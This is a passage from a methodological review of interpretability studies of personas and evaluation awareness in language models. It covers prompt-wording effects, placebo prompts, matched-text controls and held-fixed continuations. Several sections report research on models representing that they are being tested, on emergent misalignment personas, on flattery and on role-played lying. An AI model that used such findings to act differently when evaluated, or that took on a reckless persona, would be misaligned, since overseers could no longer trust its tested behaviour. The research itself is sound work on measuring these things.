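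Neither figure reaches the conventional standard of 0.80. All 36 wordings together gave 0.257. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough if models differed as much as the published scores imply. But once he averaged over wordings, the spread between models was less than a quarter of the published one. These numbers come from four models and do not transfer exactly, since the coefficient for a single wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three model families. The term for wordings exceeded the term for items in all three.

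Small processing decisions also affected the results. Published descriptions often leave out which tokens are averaged, which layers are included and how the prompt file marks a new line. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the same description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing the newline convention alone reversed the sign of a main result.

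### Scores from directions without content

A direction can score highly without carrying the intended information. In the 400 items that Noël used for scoring, the test items were mostly multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while the ordinary items were real user requests. A classifier using only the count of each word separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone was a weak cue, with an AUROC of 0.595, but it reached 0.799 on a second set, which contrasts harmful with harmless instructions.

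The original method subtracts one activation from another for each of 204 questions and averages the differences. Noël then built directions without the contrast by flipping the signs of these differences at random before averaging, while keeping the same prompts, pooling and choice of layers. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompt, these directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. They score so well partly because the method reports only the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, which gives a random direction many chances to score well. The two groups of items also differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction separates them a little.

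Noël concludes only that this score cannot establish that models represent being tested, not that they fail to represent it. The same control takes little compute for personas. A researcher can randomly swap the labels "captain" and "accountant" within each question, recompute the direction many times, and check how far the real direction's score exceeds the scores of the scrambled ones.

### Do persona directions depend on wording as much?

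Noël studied evaluation awareness, so applying his figures to personas is an inference. The method is the same, and a persona study also has to choose one introduction, such as "You are a sea captain", from many possible wordings. But there are two reasons to expect a smaller effect with personas. First, persona studies usually average over the answer, so the words of the prompt do not enter the average directly. Second, Noël's 36 wordings differ in meaning as well as phrasing, since a leaderboard and a safety trial are different situations. Two paraphrases of one captain prompt should agree better than his wordings do, though prompts for a whaling captain and a cruise ship captain might not.

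In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) extracted vectors for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer and a cashier, from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 runs for each role. Averages from two random halves of the runs agreed at a cosine of 0.993 or above. This shows that sampling noise is small, but not how much the vectors depend on the prompt's wording. The figure should be compared with Noël's 0.9995 for one wording and different tasks, not with his 0.3749 across wordings.

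Sampedro Mazon and colleagues computed each role vector as the average activation under a role prompt minus the average under a default prompt. The two kinds of prompt differ in form. For Llama, the default prompt is a single sentence about the format of the answer, and the role prompts add a description of the role to that sentence. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along one direction that all six roles shared. This direction could reflect a general shift into role-play or the longer prompt. The researchers rule out only the length of the answer and the format sentence as its source.

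Subtracting a model's activations under an accountant prompt from those under a captain prompt cancels the effects the two prompts share, including the effect of having a role description. Those effects remain when a role is compared with the default, which is how the Assistant Axis is built. If the default answers came from a shorter prompt or from none, the axis may partly reflect the presence of a role description.

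But the shared part had little effect on behaviour. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that adding the whole vector to Qwen's activations raised the share of answers that a judge model scored as fully in role and coherent by 22.8 percentage points. The role-specific part alone raised it by 16.9 points and the shared part by 4.4, compared with 2.4 for a random direction.

Several studies of behaviour find that wording matters little. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The persona explained about 90% of the variance in symptom scores and the design of the prompt about 0.5%. But the personas differed in the same symptoms that the scores measure, so a large persona effect was almost certain. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice that models wrote in a language with advice they wrote under a persona prompt.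 Across three wordings of the persona, the sizes of the 17 linguistic differences changed, but 14 kept their sign, and the other three were statistically insignificant to begin with.

*PERSONA* (2026) provides further evidence from steering, using personality vectors extracted with prompts that different language models had written. Vectors from prompts written by a model with about one billion parameters still steered Llama-3-8B well, scoring 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for prompting alone. Vectors from different wordings can therefore produce similar behaviour, but they may still point in different directions, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found for vectors from different text formats.

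Lu and colleagues used five prompts per role, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five phrasings of each instruction. If the wording-specific parts of the directions are unrelated to each other, averaging over five wordings cuts their variance to a fifth. Reporting the five directions separately would also show how much they differ, which the average hides.

### A persona, or just a sentence in front

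Comparing a persona prompt with no prompt is riskier than comparing two personas. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play strategic games, mostly versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The persona conditions put one of 16 sentences giving a name, age, occupation and traits before otherwise identical task text. The study recorded choices, not activations, but it has the same design problem.

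One version swapped the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", so that "Defect" had the lower payoff whatever the other player did. Without a persona, the model never chose "Cooperate", the option with the higher payoff, in 40 decisions. Adding any of the persona sentences that Nakajima tested reversed this preference. The reversal alone does not show that taking on a character changed how the model reasons about the game.

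As Nakajima points out, the study cannot support that conclusion because it had no placebo prompt, a meaningless prefix that matches the persona sentences in length, punctuation and position. Any sentence in front of the task might have had the same effect, and only a placebo prompt could have ruled this out. Even a real persona effect would be ambiguous, because the word "Cooperate" and the higher payoff both favoured the same option.

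The worry is realistic, because the same model reacted strongly to a change that involved no persona. In a sentence about the chance of another round, Nakajima changed "the session continues with another round" to "goes on for one more round", and moved the sentence to a different place in the prompt. Cooperation in the first round rose from 0 of 40 decisions to 37 of 40. Wording and position changed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered. In single-round games, changes in wording had almost no effect on average.

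Differences among the 16 personas are more trustworthy because all 16 prompts had a sentence added in front. In the repeated games, the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits, such as agreeable and patient, cooperated 51 to 72 percentage points more often than the other eight. The effect of adding just any sentence cannot easily explain that gap. However, the personas also differed in name, age and occupation, so the gap cannot be attributed to the traits alone.

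A persona can also be introduced into a conversation in very different ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six. Its personas describe the user rather than the character the model plays, so they bear on the effects of the model's character only by analogy. Four of the cues either stated the user's age, gender or ethnicity or implied it through a name, in the system prompt or in the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people or by a language model. Seven models answered 1,666 questions about topics such as health, salaries and politics.

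Different cues led to different conclusions about bias, even though the answers under any two cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. The answers differed significantly between groups in 1 of 24 comparisons when names were in the system prompt, but in 20 of 24 when the user's message contained explicit statements. The direction of the difference sometimes changed too. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, earlier conversations often led to higher accuracy for Black than for White users, while explicit statements led to the opposite.

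Both results can be true because the correlation is calculated over all questions and models. Some questions get a "yes" from almost every model under almost every cue. Such differences between questions are large enough to keep the correlation high even when the small differences between groups change completely. Cosines between activation vectors can hide a difference in the same way.

Weeber and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of the user's message partly to its later position. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate position, because the user's message also differs from the system prompt in role. A user who mentions being 60, for example, may seem to want advice for a 60-year-old. Weeber and colleagues note that an earlier study found more bias from system prompts than from user prompts.

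### The prompt keeps acting while the model writes

If the persona prompt set some internal variable once and then played no further part, its length and wording would matter only at the start. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested something close to this in Gemma 2 2B and two small Qwen2.5 models. He compared four prompts: a neutral persona with a neutral task, a change of persona only, a change of task only, and both changes together. At a given layer and token, the activation $h$ under the neutral prompt defines a persona effect and a task effect:

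$$
\Delta_X = h_{\text{persona}} - h_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{\text{task}} - h_{\text{neutral}}
$$

If the effects add, the activation under both changes should be close to $h_{\text{neutral}} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$. Xu replaced the real activation with this sum and measured the change in the model's predictions for the next ten tokens with KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. At the last token of the prompt in Gemma, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6 and 0.033 at layer 10, but 1.371 at layer 18. The sum also worked well in the early and middle layers at the first two tokens of the answer.

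So persona and task combine simply just as the answer begins, before the texts diverge, which makes the first few tokens an attractive place to take readings. Even there, $\Delta_X$ is not purely a speaker effect, because it also includes differences in prompt length and vocabulary. Xu's neutral persona was "a thoughtful person", while many of the others were described in full, such as an engineer with ten years of experience and a particular concern for reliability.

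Xu next replaced the persona text with "a thoughtful person" and inserted the stored sum at the last token of the prompt. If the stored sum contained the persona, the model should have continued much as it did with the full prompt. The median divergence from that continuation fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even inserting the exact activation from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64, and inserting stored sums at up to nine layers did no better.

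The reverse experiment gave a consistent result. Xu kept the persona text but subtracted the persona effect at one layer of that token, then looked for characteristic words in the output, such as "redundancy" for the engineer. They appeared in 15 of 24 cases, compared with 16 without the subtraction and 1 without the persona text. The model evidently keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. The length and wording of the prompt can therefore affect every token of the answer, and no single stored vector captures the prompt's full effect.

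The model also attends to what it has already written in character. In one of two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which the user gradually leads the model to speak as a conscious being. They edited the information that attention had stored at the model's own earlier tokens, moving it towards the Assistant persona, and then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model.

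In the other experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis only while it was writing its own turns. Readings at those turns changed as intended, but readings at the user's turns were almost the same as in a normal run, even though the model had been speaking as a different character in between. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis tracks the user during the user's turns, and that the model's own persona is active only while it writes.

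These results come from one conversation in one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. A simpler explanation is that the readings follow the user's words, which were probably the same in both runs. Either way, a reading on the Assistant Axis at a user's token is poor evidence about the character the model is playing. A study that averages over a whole conversation will mix such readings with those from the model's own turns, in proportions that depend on how much each side wrote.

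## Matched-text controls

Vocabulary, genre, length and wording all confound persona comparisons. One remedy is to compare *matched texts*, which have the same topic, format, vocabulary and length but differ in the property under study. No two texts differ only in who is speaking, so researchers have to choose which other differences to remove.

The controls in this table constrain the text increasingly tightly, from topic matching to single-token swaps. Placebo prompts and text-only baselines instead estimate how much of a result could arise without the persona.

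| Control | With the captain and the accountant | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-matched items | Both answer only questions about boiling eggs | Differences in subject | Format, vocabulary, length |
| Paraphrase | Another model rewrites both sets of answers in new words | Dependence on particular words and sentence patterns | Synonyms, tone, level of detail |
| Crossed format and content | Each persona tells some yarns and writes some numbered lists | Format as a clue to the speaker | Differences within each format |
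| Single-token swap | "You are the ship's captain" becomes "You are the ship's accountant" | Differences in prompt length, position and syntax | Everything the changed word suggests, and any text the model goes on to write |
| Placebo prompt | A text of the same length that assigns no character replaces the captain prompt | The effect of having a prompt of that length | Every effect of what the prompt is about |
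| Text-only baseline | A classifier sees the answers but no activations | Nothing | Everything, with an estimate of how well the words identify the speaker |

### What Darwin believed and what Darwin rejected

Topic is usually the first thing to match, because personas differ so much in what they talk about. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier given only word counts scored 0.73 at identifying the assigned persona from a simulated agent's posts, while one given only a summary of each agent's style scored 0.22.

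In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used topic matching to study belief. They trained a *truth probe*, a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones, on 1,600 ordinary facts. They then chose ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, and collected two sets of 120 false claims for each, one that the persona would have believed and one that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if the persona has no effect on what the network treats as true, adding it should change the probe's scores for both by the same amount.

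Llama 3.3 70B read every claim with and without the persona, and the probe scored the activation at the claim's last token. If $\Delta$ is the change in the average score when the persona is added, then

$$
\text{protection gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}
$$

Each claim is compared with itself, so a fixed difference in wording between the two sets cancels out. The gap was +0.86 with a persona prompt, and it was positive for all 15 personas. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers gave a gap of +0.93. Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's turn, where the model's own persona may be less active, but moving them to the model's turn did not significantly change the results.

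At layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the average score of the believed claims by 0.91, that of the rejected claims by 1.88, and that of claims that were true both then and now by 1.61. The gap is positive because the scores of the believed claims fell less than those of the rejected claims, so it does not mean that the model came to treat Darwin's errors as true.

To measure movement toward "true", Sturgeon and colleagues used a different scale, on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning on a persona raised the scores of the believed claims by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen 3 8B. For comparison, they tested models with *emergent misalignment*, which become broadly harmful after training on something narrow such as bad medical advice. In the Llama version, the scores of false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by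 0.28.

The protection gap of 0.93 and the lift of 0.05 are in different units, so their ratio is meaningless. The gap looks much smaller on the 0-to-1 scale. For Qwen with a persona prompt, it was 0.033 and was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas. For the fine-tuned Llama models, each scored with a probe retrained on that model, it was slightly negative (−0.029).

The gap supports the claim that a persona selectively changes how Llama scores falsehoods. The small lift supports the claim that role-play hardly moves those falsehoods toward "true". The model's behaviour is consistent with both claims. When Sturgeon and colleagues had the fine-tuned Llama models assert a claim and then challenged it, the models maintained 14.2% of the believed falsehoods and 0.5% of the rejected ones, compared with 64.9% of the truths that the figure would have accepted. When challenged about the aether,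 the fine-tuned Darwin stayed in character and withdrew the claim, saying he was not a physicist.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested how much of the gap depends on the particular person by using a prompt that never names the persona. They put 32 questions and answers about the figure's life before the claim. They compared this with two controls in the same layout, one using biographical facts drawn at random from the other 14 personas and the other using neutral facts of matched length.

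| Text before the claim | Gap in Llama 3.3 70B | Gap in Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the right person | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Shuffled facts about the other personas | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral facts copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts written by a GPT model in Wikipedia's style | +0.33 | −2.24 |

According to the paper's main text, the controls do not reproduce the effect. This is true for Qwen, although the standard errors there are about 0.4. In Llama, shuffled biographies produced three quarters of the gap, and facts about places like Antarctica produced more than a third of it. Only 0.21 of the 0.88 gap depends on the biography being of the right person. That 0.21 is the relevant measure of whether Llama judges the aether as Darwin would. The other personas also come from the past, so the shuffled biographies are part of the effect if the question is whether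 Llama judges the aether as somebody from the past would.

Topic matching also left the believed and rejected claims easy to tell apart, and a new probe trained to separate them was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), which Sturgeon and colleagues take as evidence that the model represents what a persona would endorse separately from what is true. But such high accuracy also suggests that the sets differ in more than endorsement. The believed claims are theories that respectable books once taught, while the instructions for writing the rejected ones asked for invented historical events, among other things. Text that evokes the past could make the old theories more expected without affecting belief, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may partly track how likely a statement is.

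Some sets can't be matched. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a persona lowers the score of modern truths that the figure would have rejected, such as continental drift. They could not find truths that the figure would have accepted on the same topics, so their null result for persona prompts is harder to interpret.

### The same contrast in new words

Even when both speakers discuss eggs, a feature may be responding to a single word such as "galley". Rewriting the texts can check for this. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) applied this check to features for the Big Five personality traits in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences per trait. Both sentences in a pair began with the same situation, such as someone needing reassurance after a break-up, but one continued with the reaction of a person high in the trait and the other with that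 of a person low in it.

Researchers used a feature dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model to find features that were active in at least 80 more sentences on one side of the matched pairs than on the other. From these they chose one feature per trait that also changed the model's behaviour when they steered with it. They then had every pair rewritten with different vocabulary and syntax and repeated the count.

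| Trait | High minus low, original sentences | High minus low, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

All five differences stayed above 80, and Zhang, Wang and Su conclude that the features capture the meaning of the traits. But the difference for neuroticism shrank by 45% and the one for openness by 28%. Those features may have depended partly on the original wording, or the paraphrases may have expressed the traits less clearly. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

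Passing the check is also limited evidence, because a feature that responds only to vocabulary can pass. In the published example, an offer of warm support with "kindness and hope" became gentle encouragement with "compassion and optimism". The agreeableness feature was already most active on words including "gently" and "compassion" in the original sentences. The paraphrase replaced some kind words with others, so a feature for kind vocabulary would have passed.

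The conscientiousness feature is harder to explain this way. Its strongest activations were mostly at the full stop, which high and low sentences share, so something earlier in the sentence must have made the difference. That difference could still come from a family of related words. Similarly, paraphrasing the captain's "galley" as "the ship's kitchen" would leave a feature for ships as active as before.

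### Crossing format with content

Paraphrases tend to keep a text's layout, and a probe can be nearly perfect from layout alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied evaluation awareness, as Noël did, but with probes. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Devbunova did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, choosing user requests with the same spread of lengths as the benchmark questions.

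She then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four answer options, without changing what the user wanted to know. The standard probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten requests as evaluation. It classified almost none as evaluation when the rewrite only made the tone formal and academic, which shows that it had learned the layout of a test much more than formality.

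To remedy this, Devbunova covered all four combinations of purpose and format and trained a second probe on the pooled data. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Format-balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
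| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Balancing works because format no longer predicts the label, so a probe gains nothing by relying on it. The same reasoning applies to a difference of means. If the captain and the accountant each produce yarns and lists in equal numbers, the difference between their averages is

$$
d = \tfrac12\left[\left(\bar h_{\text{captain, yarn}}-\bar h_{\text{accountant, yarn}}\right)+\left(\bar h_{\text{captain, list}}-\bar h_{\text{accountant, list}}\right)\right]
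$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation for one combination. Each bracket compares answers in the same format, so whatever yarns have in common cancels in the first and whatever lists have in common cancels in the second. The captain's yarns may still contain more boats than the accountant's. It is also worth reporting the two brackets separately, because a speaker effect that exists only in yarns would be halved in the average.

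The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that the second, balanced probe stopped relying on format, but it is less clear that it learned to detect testing. The casual "tests" were opening lines from the dialogue dataset MuTual, without the question that makes MuTual a test, and Devbunova calls them an approximation. The probe could also do well by recognising which datasets the prompts came from, because its test items came from the same datasets as its training items. A stronger check would use kinds of tests and requests that the probe had never seen.

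Rewriting can also add confounds. In Devbunova's first attempt, the rewriting model filled in answers to some of the questions, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After she removed the answers, it classified 94–95% of them as evaluation. Researchers who use a model to rewrite persona responses, such as turning a captain's yarns into lists, should therefore read a good number of the rewrites.

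### Changing one word

Persona prompts can be matched almost perfectly if a single word carries the persona. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told small models that they were a "good student", a "bad student", an "Asian student" and so on, using 16 one-token descriptions. The models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Poonia and Jain recorded only the probabilities of the answer letters, so the personas could not differ in generated text.

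They traced the effect of the changed word with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the network into another to see which of them matter. It worked as follows:

1. Pick a pair of personas, such as good and bad student, and find the questions that the first gets right and the second gets wrong.
2. Run the model on such a question with the second persona, but replace the output of one component with its output from the run with the first persona.
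3. Measure how far the score of the correct answer rises compared with the average score of all four options.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and the middle attention layers raised the correct answer most. Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers build a representation of the persona at the changed word and that attention later carries it to the answer. Patching the first feed-forward layer only at that word worked nearly as well as patching it at every position.

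The design nearly guarantees that last result, since the prompts differ nowhere else. Any changed word has to enter the network at its own position and reach the answer through attention. Replacing a word unrelated to character, such as one weekday with another, would show whether persona information takes a different route from other information.

The overall effect on answers was also small. "Good student" was right where "bad student" was wrong on 272 questions, and the reverse happened on 245. For "good" and "sharp", the numbers were 71 and 72. Most of these differences are probably on questions where any small change could flip the answer. Poonia and Jain patched only the questions on which the first persona did better, so they could trace how the word's influence moves through the model, but not whether the persona makes the model reason better or worse.

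It is hard to change only one word between prompts. Changing "You are a White student" to "You are an Asian student" also changes the article, and 4 of the 10 pairs have this problem. Swapping "captain" for "accountant" would have it too, unless the wording avoids "a" and "an", as in "the ship's captain" and "the ship's accountant". The tokenizer must also treat "captain" and "accountant" as one token each. And the swap can't separate the effect of the captain persona from the effect of the word "captain", which would activate sea-related representations even in a prompt about somebody else's captain.

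Swapping the persona in a prompt can clearly change a network's activations but hardly affect its output. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B short descriptions of demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and had it predict their answers to opinion surveys. At certain attention heads, groups with similar opinions in real surveys also had similar activations. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

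### Placebo prompts

Most persona prompts are too long for a one-word swap. A placebo text at least controls for length, which Nakajima's comparison of games with and without persona sentences did not. *The Quine Test* (2026), which gave models written self-descriptions as system prompts, used 529 words of prose about ocean currents as its placebo. That text would be a poor control for a sea captain persona because the topics overlap. The study also ran the models with no system prompt, repeated the baseline with new random seeds to measure each model's consistency across runs, and moved some descriptions into the user's message.

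*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested whether financial agents stay in character better when the prompt repeats their persona at every step. The placebo condition replaced the repeated persona with regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. On a measure of how well an agent's language fitted its intended persona, agents with the repeated persona scored 87.3%. Extra text alone evidently did not help, since agents with the placebo scored 62.7%, compared with 66.5% for those that saw the persona only at the start.

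In the same experiment, the agents' financial behaviour did not differ significantly between the placebo and the repeated persona when all three personas were pooled (p = 0.72). The repeated persona had changed behaviour a lot, but in opposite directions for different personas, so the changes cancelled. A study that pools a cautious accountant with a reckless captain could miss a large effect in the same way.

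A placebo that resembles a persona prompt more closely is not always better. *PsyAgent* (2026) used a control prompt with the same structure as the real one and nearly the same average length (513.92 tokens against 514.27), but with content from a mismatched profile. The paper warns that the mismatch may introduce contradictory cues. If so, the control made the model worse at its persona than neutral text would have, and the comparison overstates how much the right profile helps. A placebo for the captain has the same difficulty, because describing someone else brings in another character, and text that describes no one is a different kind of text from a character description.

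Padding a prompt with repeated filler controls only for length, because the filler has no topic or character. *Rift* (2026) compared honest prompts with longer ones that told a small model to play a role and lie, and measured how widely the activations spread across dimensions. The spread was 1.489 times as large for the lie prompts. When the honest prompts were padded to equal length with copies of "Note:", the ratio fell to 1.326. This removed a third of the excess, but the measure still separated all 20 pairs. *Rift* concludes that the remaining gap is about deception, but the lie prompts also contained role-play instructions, and a long run of identical tokens can shift activations in its own way, as Shi and colleagues found with slashes.

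The placebo for a conversation is a dialogue with neutral content. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied dialogues containing hints about the *user's* identity, such as slang or holidays. They compared each dialogue with a second version that covered the same topics but had neutral remarks in place of the hints. Had they used the bare final question as the control, the difference would have included every effect of having had a conversation. The larger the activation difference between the two versions, the more the model's film recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. The same design would suit a captain persona that reveals its trade over several turns.

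### What the words alone can predict

Raimondi and Gabbrielli's word-count classifier is one kind of text-only baseline. Other studies have compared their probes with several kinds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained classifiers of the same type as its probe on single words, on words and word pairs, on short runs of characters, and on text length alone, then used the best one as its baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) added 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation. It also trained a probe on the average of the token vectors before the network processed them, which shows how well a probe performs with the words alone.

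*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that

$$
h_{\text{adds}} = \text{probe's peak accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the strongest baseline}
$$

is above zero. The rule is useful but slightly generous to the probe, because a peak is the best of many layers. *Represented but misread* avoids this in its comparisons between models by always reading the probe two thirds of the way through the network.

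Activation probes often outperform text-only classifiers by a small margin, which leaves little of their performance that only the activations could explain. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied answers that flatter the user. Its word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probe on Gemma-3-12B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe led by 0.03 to 0.08.

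In persona studies, a baseline given the persona prompt will always identify the persona, because the prompt states it. A baseline given only the model's reply is fairer, but the activations also carry information from the prompt through attention. A probe that beats the reply-only baseline may therefore be detecting only traces of the prompt's wording, such as the word "captain". The cleanest test uses identical replies after both prompts, so that the reply-only baseline can't do better than chance.

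### Matching or regression

Instead of matching texts, a researcher can regress out the surface variables. When Sahoo and colleagues did this, it removed every difference, because their labels and benchmarks coincided. Weaker correlations cause a milder form of the same problem.

Robbani faced this confound with the survey groups. People with neighbouring levels of education and income tend to have similar opinions, but the labels for those levels also have similar wording, so the labels alone could have made the activations similar. When Robbani controlled for label similarity, the correlation between activations and real opinions fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for education and income. Some of the lost correlation probably reflected only the wording of the labels. But a network that had learned how opinions change with education would have produced distances that correlate with the labels, so the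 control would also have removed some of the correlation that came from this knowledge. A significant correlation remained after the control for five of the six kinds of group.

In a simple case the size of the over-correction is easy to calculate. Suppose the speaker changes an activation by $\beta$ and style has no effect on it at all, but speaker and style have a correlation of $r$ across the answers. A researcher regresses the activation on style, subtracts the prediction, and compares the captain with the accountant on what is left. The expected difference is

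$$
\beta\,(1-r^2)
$$

If speaker and style correlate at $r=0.9$, regressing out style leaves only 19% of a real speaker effect, and at $r=1$ it leaves none, because the regression attributes everything the two variables share to style.

Removing a style direction from the activations also removes part of the persona structure. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes that if two directions have a cosine of $\rho$, projecting out one leaves $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length. The overlap of 0.182 between persona and style in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* is also a share of squared length, so projecting out style there would remove about 18% of the persona structure, which is tolerable. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which linear removal methods deleted useful information along with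 their target.

Fitting speaker and style in the same regression avoids this bias if their effects are additive, but it makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the speaker effect grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 2.3 at $r=0.9$. *Hidden not Deleted* derives the same expression, with $\rho$ in place of $r$, as the least amplification that a linear map needs to delete one direction while leaving the other intact. When captains almost never write like accountants, the data contain little information about whether speaker or style matters, and no formula can recover what is missing.

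Matching can over-correct too, especially when researchers select texts instead of writing new ones. Suppose 20 of 100 captain answers contain no nautical words, and the model dropped the persona and answered as the Assistant in 15 of those 20 but in none of the other 80. If being in character shifts some activation by 4 units, the average shift over all 100 answers is 3.4. A researcher who matches vocabulary by keeping only the 20 plain answers will measure an average shift of 1, because the model was playing the captain in only 5 of them. Asking for both stories and lists under every captain prompt, and keeping all the answers, avoids this selection. Checking that the model stayed in character when it wrote the lists is harder, because a judge who looks for nautical language will reject plain answers that were in character.

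## Holding the continuation fixed

With a *held-fixed continuation*, researchers prepare one reply and run the network over it twice, once after the captain prompt and once after the accountant prompt. Because the words of the reply are identical, any difference in the activations has to come from the prompts. Lu and colleagues instead let each character write its own answers, so the wording could differ too.

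### One reply behind two prompts

In *teacher forcing*, the researcher supplies each next token instead of letting the sampling program pick it. The network still computes its activations and a probability for every possible next token, but its predictions don't affect the text. If the prepared reply starts with "Place the egg", the network receives those words after the captain prompt too, even if it gave "Ahoy" a 90% probability.

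For the egg question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put the question to the model behind a neutral prompt that describes no speaker, and save the answer as a list of tokens.
2. Run the network over the captain prompt, the question and the saved answer, and record the activation at every token of the answer.
3. Do the same behind the accountant prompt.
4. Check that the answer consists of exactly the same tokens in both runs. Comparing the visible text is not enough, because a tokenizer can split the same letters in different ways.
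5. Subtract the two activations at each token, and average the differences over the answer.
6. Repeat with other questions, and count each question as one observation, however many tokens its answer has.

For an answer of $T$ tokens, the result is

$$
\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t^{\text{captain}} - h_t^{\text{accountant}}\right)
$$

In the simplified model where each activation is a word vector plus a speaker vector, each word's share is now the same for both personas, so the word vectors cancel and the difference contains only the speaker effect. In a real network, the two effects separate less cleanly because the prompt also changes how the network processes each word. Subtracting the averages would give the same $\delta$, but the differences at individual tokens show where in the answer the effect arises.

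*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes an early version of this method, which runs the same instruction and response after each of two contrasting prompts, records the activation after each token of the response, and subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's. The responses came from ordinary instruction datasets. These differences controlled the model much better than a single direction applied to every input, which suggests that a prompt's effect depends partly on the text that follows it.

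### A reckless writer and a cautious one

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf held the text fixed to look for a representation of its author. Nadaf was investigating what causes emergent misalignment. Possibly, the model infers what sort of person would write the narrow bad data, then writes as that person on every subject. If so, the representation of the author should exist before the harmful training begins.

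Nadaf therefore used an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model answered 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) after a neutral prompt that asked for a direct and concise answer. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt describing a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once after a prompt describing a carefully cautious one. The descriptions came in 12 pairs, matched in length. Nadaf checked that the answers were identical by comparing hashes of the two token lists, which are short codes that change if any token does.

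For each domain, Nadaf collected the differences from 24 middle layers and kept the four directions that captured most of their variation. These four directions define a *subspace*, a small slice of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The overlap between two subspaces of $k$ directions each is

$$
\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i
$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between them. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces of four directions would overlap by about $4/5120$, or 0.0008.

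The persona subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, with the six pairs of domains ranging from 0.479 to 0.545. This average is 657 times the value for random subspaces, but random subspaces are a weak baseline because networks do not use all 5,120 dimensions equally. Nadaf also built subspaces for topic, and these overlapped with the persona subspaces by about 62 times the random value. The overlap between persona subspaces is still far higher, so the four domains seem to share something specific to the reckless and cautious prompts.

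That shared part could just be style. Nadaf extracted style subspaces the same way, from pairs of prompts such as formal and casual or terse and florid.

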